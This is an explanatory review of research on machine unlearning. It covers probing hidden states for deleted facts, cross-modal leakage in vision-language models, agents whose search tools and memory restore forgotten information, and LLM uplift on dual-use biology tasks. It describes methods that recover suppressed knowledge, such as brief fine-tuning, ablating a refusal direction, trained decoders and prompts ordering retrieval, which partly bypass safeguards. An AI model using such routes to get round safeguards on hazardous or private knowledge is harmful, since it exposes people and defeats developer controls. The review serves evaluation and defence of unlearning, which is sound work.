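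Tests with personal facts may underestimate the risk that a model will reconstruct deleted information. General knowledge doesn't help a model work out whether an invented person likes diving in warm water, so without that person's data it has almost nothing to start from. But a scientific procedure has to obey known laws, so a capable model could fill many gaps from what it knows about chemistry or biology.

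They could also overestimate it, because a roughly correct preference counts as a leak, while a procedure may fail if one step is wrong. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model has an 18.3% chance of recovering each one, independently of the others. Its chance of recovering all ten is about 1 in 24 million. If nine of the steps are in every textbook, the chance rises to 18.3%. An average over unrelated facts is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can recover a skill, which depends on the steps that are hardest to recover.

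How much usefulness a model loses when a skill is removed depends on which facts the skill can be derived from. If it depends on a few specialised facts that the model can't derive, unlearning those might be enough and do little other damage. If it follows from facts that doctors and chemists need, removing every way to derive it would make the model much less useful to them. Researchers could test which case is more common with harmless skills. They could train one model without any examples of a particular glazing technique and make another unlearn it, leave general chemistry in both, and measure how well each can work out the technique.

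## What remains in hidden layers and written reasoning

A model that stops giving a deleted answer may have lost the fact, or it may still compute the fact without outputting it. To tell which, researchers examine the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the fact can appear there even when the final answer omits it.

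### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to read off a property of the input. Suppose the workshop wants to know whether an unlearned model still recognises its recipe book. A tester runs the model on passages from the book and on similar passages from elsewhere, and saves the vector z that one layer produces for each passage. The simplest probe estimates the probability that a passage came from the book as

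p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The tester fits the probe's weights w and constant b on some of the passages, without changing the model, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers the property can be read from.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but later layers may not use it. *PatchLens* (2026) makes this point about the logit lens, a related tool that applies the model's output step to an earlier layer. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may have disappeared by the last layer.

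Failing to find a capability in the hidden layers is also inconclusive. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. The vectors worked best in early to middle layers, but the answer first became readable with the logit lens a median of 12 layers later, and for capitals in one Llama model it never did. The paper attributes this to the vectors encoding a process instead of an answer. If so, a probe for answers might easily miss a skill.

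### An audit in bits

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (January 2026), Goel, Ritter and Gurevych used probes to check five unlearning methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference (which adds ordinary training on the retain set), NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and RMU. The material to forget came from the benchmarks TOFU, which has 200 invented authors, and MUSE, which uses BBC news and Harry Potter.

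The probes predicted whether a passage belonged to the forget set. Goel and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a random forget-set passage above a random passage from outside the set, so guessing would score 50%. They report that the probes could still detect membership after every major method they tried. They plot the scores for each layer but give numbers only for the final layer.

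For those results, they split the information about membership into removed information, which only the original model has, and residual (or redundant) information, which both the original and unlearned models have. To estimate the residual part, they train one probe on each model and push the two probes towards identical predictions. Any information about membership that these matched probes still recover must be available in both models. The table gives the results for Llama on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely the model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the forget set, with 1 as a perfect match.

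| Method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Residual (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

If half the passages come from the forget set, a detector that is right 86% of the time provides about 0.41 bits of information about whether a passage belongs to that set, and one that is right 67% of the time provides about 0.08. The retrained model is the right baseline, and its near-zero score shows that the wording of the passages doesn't reveal their membership. SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by their outputs, but nearly twice as much information remains after SimNPO.

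The removed and residual information should add up to the same total for every unlearning method, because that total is what the original model contained. The measured amounts add up to 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so they aren't fully reliable. Goel and colleagues describe their residual figure as a lower bound, so gradient ascent may leave much more than 0.41 bits. The ranking of the methods by residual information is more reliable, since it was the same for all three models on both benchmarks.

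Goel and colleagues tested whether the residual information matters by correlating it with the success of two known attacks on models of up to 7 billion parameters. One attack fine-tunes the unlearned model on a few harmless examples, and the other removes an internal direction associated with refusal. The correlation was 0.60–0.71 for the first attack and 0.45–0.56 for the second. A standard membership test based on output probabilities did worse in every case, with correlations of 0.24–0.51. The audit is therefore a useful warning sign, but it accounts for only a fifth to a half of the variation in attack success, and it can't establish that the attacks exploit the residual information.

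Goel and colleagues also turned the probes into a filter. The system declines to answer when the probes on the original and unlearned models agree that a question probably concerns the forget set. This raised RMU's forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83 with little loss of general usefulness. But the filter requires the developer to keep running the original model, which still contains everything the developer was supposed to delete.

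### From membership to content

Recognising that a question concerns a deleted author takes much less knowledge than answering it. A model that has learned to refuse such questions has to recognise them, so a probe could succeed even if the model had lost every fact about the author.

The 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Forget?* replies to this objection with probes that generate text. For each layer, it copies the model's output step, trains the copy on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers, and tests it on the other 20%. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John, a Llama 2 model that had unlearned the material with NPO answered 2004, but the copy attached to layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

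The paper also tested hazardous knowledge, using the biology questions from WMDP without their answer options. After unlearning with gradient difference, NPO or SimNPO, the model's own answers revealed almost nothing, but the decoders still recovered substantial content. They recovered even more after RMU, although RMU had looked best on the multiple-choice version (31.2% correct, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO) and earlier linear probes had found little in the model's hidden layers. RMU's low residual score in the audit is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because a yes-or-no linear probe can miss content that a decoder recovers.

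These decoders have the opposite weakness, in that they can learn facts themselves. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. Unless the training and test questions covered different authors, a decoder could learn an author's details in training and use them in the test. Running the same decoders on a model that never saw the forget set would show how much of the recovery comes from the decoders' own learning. The paper instead compares the decoders with the original model and with the unlearned model's own answers.

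*TULIP* (2026) uses such a control in a related experiment. It inserts hidden states from a model that knows a fact into one that never learned it. If the second model produces the fact, the inserted states must have carried it. When the states were inserted beyond a certain layer, which varies widely between inputs, the second model produced the answer as well as the first. Those later layers therefore do general work that unlearning should leave alone, and the fact itself forms earlier.

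Another objection is that a decoder may extract something the unlearned model could never use. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* has some evidence against this from the model's own outputs. On the MUSE news questions, NPO lowered the leakage score for 64 sampled answers only from 96.4 to 90.9, so repeated asking still brought out most of the content. NPO also cut the score for reproducing articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, but 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised it to 41.5. Some of that recovery is new learning, but a model that had lost the articles would presumably have needed much more training to get so close to its original score.

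The paper's remedy trains the model against the decoders, so that even a well-trained decoder extracts little. After the same fine-tuning attack, the word-for-word score was 26.8, which is 35% lower than the 41.3 for a method designed to resist such attacks, although the paper's stated figure is 61%. The leakage score for 64 sampled answers was still 80.6, so training against one kind of probe evidently reduces the remaining information without removing it.

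The most relevant test also depends on who can access the hidden states. Someone who downloads an open model can train a decoder on its hidden states and recover information from the middle layers, even if the model never uses it. A customer who can only send questions to a company's model can't do this, so repeated sampling is the more relevant test for them.

### Names, faces and fused layers

If a developer uses written questions to remove a fact from a vision-language model, the layers after fusion, which process image and text together, may still contain that fact when the model is given a photograph. Few studies have tested this directly on unlearned models. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as future work, probing the associations between images and text after unlearning.

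*CAUSE* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest look so far. It made LLaVA-1.5 unlearn people using only questions with pictures, then compared the model's hidden states for the picture and name versions of the same question. The two versions produced distinct hidden states, and unlearning shifted them by different amounts. Unlearning with NPO also affected the answers unequally, lowering accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from 88% to 44% with a picture but only from 74% to 68% with a name. This transfer was much weaker than UNLINK-VL found in newer models.

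Li and colleagues measured how similar the vectors were, which shows that the vectors changed but not whether they still encode the fact. The same limit applies to *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which maps how much unlearning changes activations in Qwen2.5-VL and finds that standard methods change them little, especially for text inputs.

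Researchers have run probes on simpler unlearned models. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) studied models that match images to captions but don't generate text. After unlearning, a linear classifier could still identify the forgotten classes from the image features, because the method had broken the match between image and caption but left the features intact. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, similarly found that most of the 12 methods tested on image classifiers changed the final decision but left the relevant features in the middle layers.

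*Where Identity Lives* (Ko, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examines where a VLM stores what it knows about a person. Ko and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the wrong face or name so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations in one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. Names mattered most in layers 0–5 and faces in layers 7–12. To test whether such layers store the facts or only pass them along, they copied weights from a model that had learned the people into one that hadn't. Copying the feed-forward weights alone restored 79% of what copying both the feed-forward and attention weights restored.

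This fits what Venhoff and colleagues found in LLaVA and makes it more plausible that an edit to the early layers would block names but not faces. The separation also has a practical use. Ko and colleagues made LLaVA unlearn people first by name and then by picture. Accuracy on written questions about other people fell from 36% to 18% when they updated the whole language model, but only to 34% when they confined each step to its own layers.

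The separation may be less clean elsewhere. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) compared updates to the language parts, the vision parts and both. None was consistently best, which suggests that what remained of a person's identity was spread across the pathways. Ko and colleagues used invented profiles, and they warn that the pattern may be less sharp for real people who appear widely online.

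### The probe that scored over 90%

*Watch Out Your Album!* (Ju, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that a probe scored over 90% on content the model never revealed when asked. The models tested had not undergone unlearning, but the result is relevant to what a probe can detect in fused layers.

Researchers fine-tuned vision-language models on ordinary picture questions, but stamped half of the pictures with one of five invented usernames and its ID number, both unrelated to the questions. They then showed Qwen-VL new pictures containing only a username, either one of those five or one of five it had never seen, and asked for the ID. It got none right, but a linear probe on its final layer was more than 90% accurate.

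The probe only classified whether the username was one of the five from training; it did not recover the ID numbers. The username was visible in the picture, and the same ten names appeared in the probe's training and test pictures, so the probe could do well by learning the list. When the question asked for the username, a probe on the model before fine-tuning was already right 85.5% of the time, so the evidence of memory is the improvement over that baseline. Ju and colleagues conclude that the model had linked each username to its ID, but their test can't show this.

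A better experiment would combine these methods on an unlearned VLM. Researchers could train a decoder on hidden states from questions that name a person, then test whether it produces the deleted fact from the hidden states for that person's photograph. If it does, the two pathways lead to a shared representation that survived unlearning. The test would need a comparison model that never learned the fact. It would also need photographs not used in unlearning, since Chew and colleagues point out that a model may forget particular training examples instead of the person in them.

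### Cutting the link from a picture to a fact

*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, November 2026), from the same group as *CAUSE*, tries a narrower kind of removal. It aims to stop a picture from leading to a fact while keeping the fact available to anyone who asks in text.

The method compares hidden states from reasoning that reveals the fact with hidden states from harmless reasoning about the same picture. It edits along the directions in which they differ, after removing any overlap with behaviour the model should keep. Next, it finds the point in the model's written reasoning where the fact, or an invented substitute, first appears. Training makes the model less likely to produce that continuation and more likely to describe what is visible. For the smaller model in the study, the edit had 81,920 adjustable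 values, about 0.002% of the model.

Li and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on an extended version of CLEAR and measured how often its written reasoning revealed facts specific to the target. They repeated the test with pictures shuffled between questions and with blank pictures.

| Picture shown | Leaks before | Leaks after |
|---|---|---|
| The target's picture | 50.3% | 7.4% |
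| A shuffled picture | 22.5% | 19.0% |
| A blank picture | 15.5% | 13.2% |

Leakage drops sharply in the first row and only slightly in the rows below it, which shows that the edit's effect depends on the picture and isn't a general ban on the fact. But leakage is now lower with the target's picture than with a blank one. If the edit had only removed what the picture contributed, the two rates should be about equal. The model may instead have learned to avoid the fact when shown that face, and that avoidance could itself be a clue.

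Checking only the final answers would have missed most of this. NPO and the new method left the answers about equally similar to the originals, with scores of 27.9 and 26.7, compared with 30.2 before unlearning. But after NPO, the reasoning still revealed the target 36.2% of the time. NPO also increased the share of responses whose reasoning contained invented details, such as another person's name, from 36.5% to 52.6%, while the new method reduced it to 18.4%.

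The results were weaker on an extended version of MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5. Leakage in the reasoning fell from 98.9% to 35.3% when the model wrote free-form answers, but was still 69.1% on classification questions. The score for answers about other people fell from 68.9 to 59.4, so the edit also affected answers outside its target.

Li and colleagues describe the removal as behavioural and don't claim to have erased a pathway inside the model. Since the training penalises reasoning that states the fact, the model may have learned to leave the fact out of its text while still computing it. Probing the edited model with the target's picture would test this, but the study doesn't include such a probe.

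### Whether the fact itself should stay

For privacy, the narrower aim is often the right one. A stranger who photographs someone on a train shouldn't be able to get that person's name, employer and home town from the picture, but colleagues who already know the name may have good reasons to ask about that person's published work. Deleting the facts would prevent both uses and would probably damage related knowledge.

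Cutting the link makes identification harder, but it protects the record only when the stranger has nothing but the face. If a name badge in the photograph or another face-recognition service supplies the name, the model will still answer in text, as its developer intended.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning". It would call this kind of edit suppression or policy control unless the developer compared the edited model with a retrained one. A developer could do that here by retraining a small model on the same biographies and photographs with the connection between them removed, then checking whether the edited model behaves like it. The label matters to someone who has asked for their data to be deleted, because the data is still in the model after this edit.

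When the knowledge itself is dangerous, blocking one input pathway is not enough if people can still reach it through another. For example, a model may no longer give a hazardous procedure when shown a photograph of laboratory equipment, but still give it in answer to a typed question.

Link removal could still help if the dangerous step is interpreting the image, such as working out from a micrograph why an experiment failed. But a user with some training could describe the micrograph in words, and the model would still have the knowledge to diagnose the problem.

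## Agents that can search, read documents and remember

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it can call a tool such as a search engine, read the result, and call more tools before it answers. Many agents also store notes for later conversations. A retrieved page or a stored note can supply a fact that the model's weights no longer encode, so testing the model alone can't establish what the agent will reveal.

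### Models that never learned the material

The cleanest way to remove a capability is to leave the relevant material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text related to biological threats. They trained several text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered data, which gave them the comparison model that most unlearning studies lack.

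The filter looked for key terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents, which the creators of WMDP had collected for unlearning hazardous biology. The stronger version removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For the final phase, the weaker version passed these documents to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them. The stronger filter therefore probably removed a lot of harmless biology, though the models did as well as before on tests of unrelated knowledge.

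A model can answer many of WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions without knowing any biology, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also had the models rate each answer separately, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps isn't many, because anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more. Suitable text may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

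Next, O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt. They had a model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made models fail even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who first trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

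This test is easy by design. It shows that a model can repeat a fact it never learned, which takes little more than reading. It doesn't show whether a model never trained on virology could use a set of papers to plan an experiment or work out why one had failed.

### Unlearned models with a search tool

In the more common case, someone adds tools to an unlearned model. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (August 2026), using questions about the Harry Potter books and 100 famous people. They applied NPO to unlearn this material, then gave the model web search, Wikipedia and local databases of book passages and biographies. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores on the facts it was meant to forget. For the famous people, the score is the percentage of the correct answer's words that appear in the response in the right order.

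| Model | Books | Famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Original with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| Unlearned | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| Unlearned with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |

Without tools, unlearning lowered the score by 74% for the books and 23% for the famous people. With tools, it lowered the scores by only 31% and 8%. The unlearned model with tools also scored higher on the famous people than the original model did without tools, so some of what Chen and colleagues call recovery is information the original model never had. The fairer comparison is with the original model using the same tools.

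When the model ran inside the agent software with the tools switched off, it scored 45.8 for the famous people, so the tools account for nearly all of the rise. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the tools removed almost all of the effect of unlearning. Unlearning lowered that model's score from 58.2 to 28.3 without tools, but only from 86.7 to 86.0 with them.

Some of these answers still came from the weights. One question was where a writer named King, known for horror and suspense, was born. Without tools, the unlearned model answered that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. With tools, it ran a search, reported that the results didn't give a birthplace, and then answered "based on general knowledge" that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. The search changed only the context, and in the new context the model gave the answer that NPO had suppressed.

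### Training a model not to look

Chen and colleagues add a second stage of training that penalises the model for searching for the fact as well as for giving it in an answer. The model attempts each question four times in a simulated environment with tools, and another model scores each complete attempt.

| What happens when the question concerns a deleted fact | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model refuses or gives an uninformative answer | +1.0 |
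| The answer is ambiguous, with no clear leak | +0.3 |
| The model searches for the fact but exposes nothing | −0.5 |
| Related information appears along the way | −1.0 |
| The final answer reveals the fact | −2.0 |

Training reinforces whichever of the four attempts score above their average. If the rewards are +1, −0.5, −1 and −2, the average is −0.625, so training strongly reinforces the refusal (+1) but also slightly reinforces the search that found nothing (−0.5). To keep the model from refusing everything, Chen and colleagues also train it on questions it should answer and on 80 unrelated tool tasks, such as checking a calendar for conflicts.

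With tools, this training lowered the score for the famous people from 68.6 to 47.5 and for the books from 29.8 to 15.8. With the tools switched off, the score for the famous people was 45.1, so tools now added only 2.4 points. Most of the remaining score came from knowledge that the first round of unlearning had failed to suppress. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 60.6 to 55.8, so the model also became less useful on related subjects.

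The training carried over to other search tools of the same type, but a user could partly bypass it by ordering the model to retrieve evidence before answering. That prompt raised the score from 47.5 to 59.6. Without the second stage, the same prompt produced a score of 89.9.

The agent also still used tools on 63.6% of the questions about deleted facts, down from 76.6%. The training seems to have changed what the model did with its findings more than whether it looked. This matters because the adversary in Chen and colleagues' study is a developer who downloads the model, chooses its tools and tries to recover the fact, and who can therefore read the search results directly. The study measures leaks only in the final answer, so an answer can count as a success even when the fact is in the developer's logs.

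### The worst case over weights, memory and tools

After someone deletes a fact from an agent's memory, the model can regenerate it from its weights, and the fact then returns to the memory. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls this loop backflow. The developer therefore has to remove the fact from both the memory and the weights. Even then, the remaining notes may imply the deleted one, as with the diver's photographs.

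Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, propose a definition that covers every route. Their benchmark, AUBench, appeared in October 2026 and separates an agent's weights, memory and tools. They define the recoverability of a set of deleted facts as

Rec = sup E[S(x; c, a)]

Here S measures how much of the answer to question x someone can recover, c is a condition such as weights alone or weights with search, and a is a strategy for prompting the agent. E is the average over the questions, and sup is the highest average across all allowed conditions and strategies. If someone can recover 5% of the facts from the weights, 10% from the memory and 60% from the search tool, recoverability is 60%. Averaging the three routes would give 25%, which understates how much can be recovered. Removal succeeds if recoverability is below a chosen limit and the agent loses no more than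 a chosen amount of usefulness.

The definition averages over questions before it picks the worst route, so it can understate what an attacker can learn by combining routes. Suppose memory reveals half of the facts and search reveals the other half. Each route scores 50%, but someone who uses both gets all the facts. The definition accounts for this only if the permitted strategies include using both routes, much as protection for census tables has to cover all the tables together.

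Lin and colleagues made two 8-billion-parameter models unlearn ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They tried gradient difference, NPO and GA+KL, which the table lists as KL. The memory came from Mem0, and the search tool covered a fixed set of local pages. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The last column gives the highest of the four scores in each row, which applies the definition to the conditions tested.

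| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gradient difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1, KL | 47.9 | 45.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3, gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3, KL | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
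| Qwen3, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

For Qwen3, KL looks like the best method when the model answers from its weights alone, but the worst when all conditions are included. A developer who tested only the model on its own would have chosen the method that leaked most in the complete agent.

Adding search lowered every score, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. A note in the paper gives one reason, which is that the memory and the local pages contained no record of the forgotten authors, so the agents had nothing to retrieve about them. But search also halved the average score for the other 190 authors, from 34.9 to 17.3, although the tool was supposed to cover them. Qwen3 left up to 58% of its answers about forgotten authors empty. With two of the three methods, Llama searched on more than 95% of the questions and still answered worse than it did without search.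 These agents couldn't use the tool properly, so we can't tell from their low scores whether search restores deleted facts.

The memory results are harder to interpret. With memory, scores on the forgotten authors rose in five of six cases, and Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restores access to deleted knowledge. But if the memory held no record of those authors, it can only have helped indirectly. Notes about other authors might have shown the model how to phrase its answers, which would raise a score based on shared words. Or they might have prompted the model to recall facts still in its weights.

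One example suggests that facts came back. Asked about the early life of Raven Marais, an author it was meant to forget, Qwen3 made up a childhood when it answered from its weights alone, but with memory it correctly mentioned that her mother was a zoologist. Either the weights still held this detail or the memory contained a record of it. The memory stores may have been less clean than the note suggests, since the paper describes the dataset as having web records for all 200 authors.

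AUBench's results therefore show that forgetting in the bare model doesn't predict how the agent will behave, but they don't measure recovery through tools. To measure that, researchers could choose five of the ten forgotten authors at random, put records of them into the stores, and compare the scores for those five with the scores for the other five. They would also need to give the original model the same memory and tools, since Lin and colleagues tested it with neither.

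### Who should block the search

Chen and colleagues want the model itself to avoid the search, because a company that releases a model's weights can't control which tools other people attach. In their example, the company makes the model unlearn copyrighted books, another developer adds web search to build a writing assistant, and the assistant reproduces passages from the books.

Training the model not to look up a passage doesn't keep it secret from a user who can type the same query into a search engine. It can still help a publisher who objects to the assistant reproducing its text, even if the text appears elsewhere, or a person who doesn't want the assistant to volunteer an old scandal about them to someone who asked only about their job. But a developer who controls the tools can force the search or switch to a model that never went through unlearning.

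Another option is to control the tools and sources. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model on filtered data, keep its weights private and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. Filtering makes this possible because the knowledge is then only in the database, and the company controls access to it. If the model is open, anyone can attach their own database.

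Access control stops an independent searcher only if it covers the source itself. If one agent's search tool blocks the apprentice's post about Harbour Green, the rival can still open it in a browser. If the website takes the post down, neither the rival nor any agent can read it unless someone has kept a copy.

Another option is to accept that unlearning can't block access to public information. Chen and colleagues partly agree, saying that an answer that cites a retrieved source isn't always a failure. O'Brien and colleagues go further in a footnote, saying that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker limited help, because a person could use the tool directly. By the standard of baseline inference, this is right about a recipe already on the web.

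The argument is less convincing for skills, because someone can have a source and still be unable to use it. An agent may pick a reliable page out of hundreds, explain it to someone who couldn't otherwise follow it, and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. How much this adds is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from biology.

### What the model adds to a public source

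In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard computer-based biology problems. Some could use the internet but no language models, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was between three and four times as high with models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, compared with 22% for experts.

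These novices could all search, so the models added something beyond search access. The only task set on which the models didn't help was one in which every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. The group without models scored 58.2% on it, and the group with them scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, much of the models' value lay in finding and selecting the right source. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models sometimes refused to help.

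Zhang and colleagues also found that answers written with models were 37 percentage points more likely to show that a major error had been corrected, while independent explanation hardly changed. However, a language model rated the answers, and the margin of error for the 37-point difference runs from 6 to 67 points. Only 12% of the participants with models said error detection was the most useful kind of help, so they may not have noticed where the benefit came from.

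The advantage was much smaller in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus models. The tasks covered skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

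With so few successes, the trial probably could not have detected even a doubling of the odds. People with models did get further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like.

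There is reason to doubt that the need for hands-on skill will keep protecting us whatever a model can retrieve. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The novices' lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of the explanation, and we can learn little from the trial about what current models would add.

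Agents can now do some of this work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on tasks that combine biology with software, and the best agents match or exceed human experts on these tasks. In one laboratory trial, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that trained experts, unlike novices, would gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

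The footnote by O'Brien and colleagues therefore applies to the kind of question they tested, which a single passage can answer. For longer tasks, a model's help could come from specialised knowledge in its weights, which filtering removes, or from a general ability to read and reason, which filtering leaves intact. Nobody has separated the two, but researchers could do so by testing novices on a harmless laboratory skill. One group would have only a search engine, a second would also have a filtered model, and a third would have a search engine and an unfiltered model of the same size. If both groups with models did equally well, and better than the group without one, filtering would offer little protection once a search tool was available. If only the unfiltered model helped, removing the knowledge would still be worthwhile even though every source was public.
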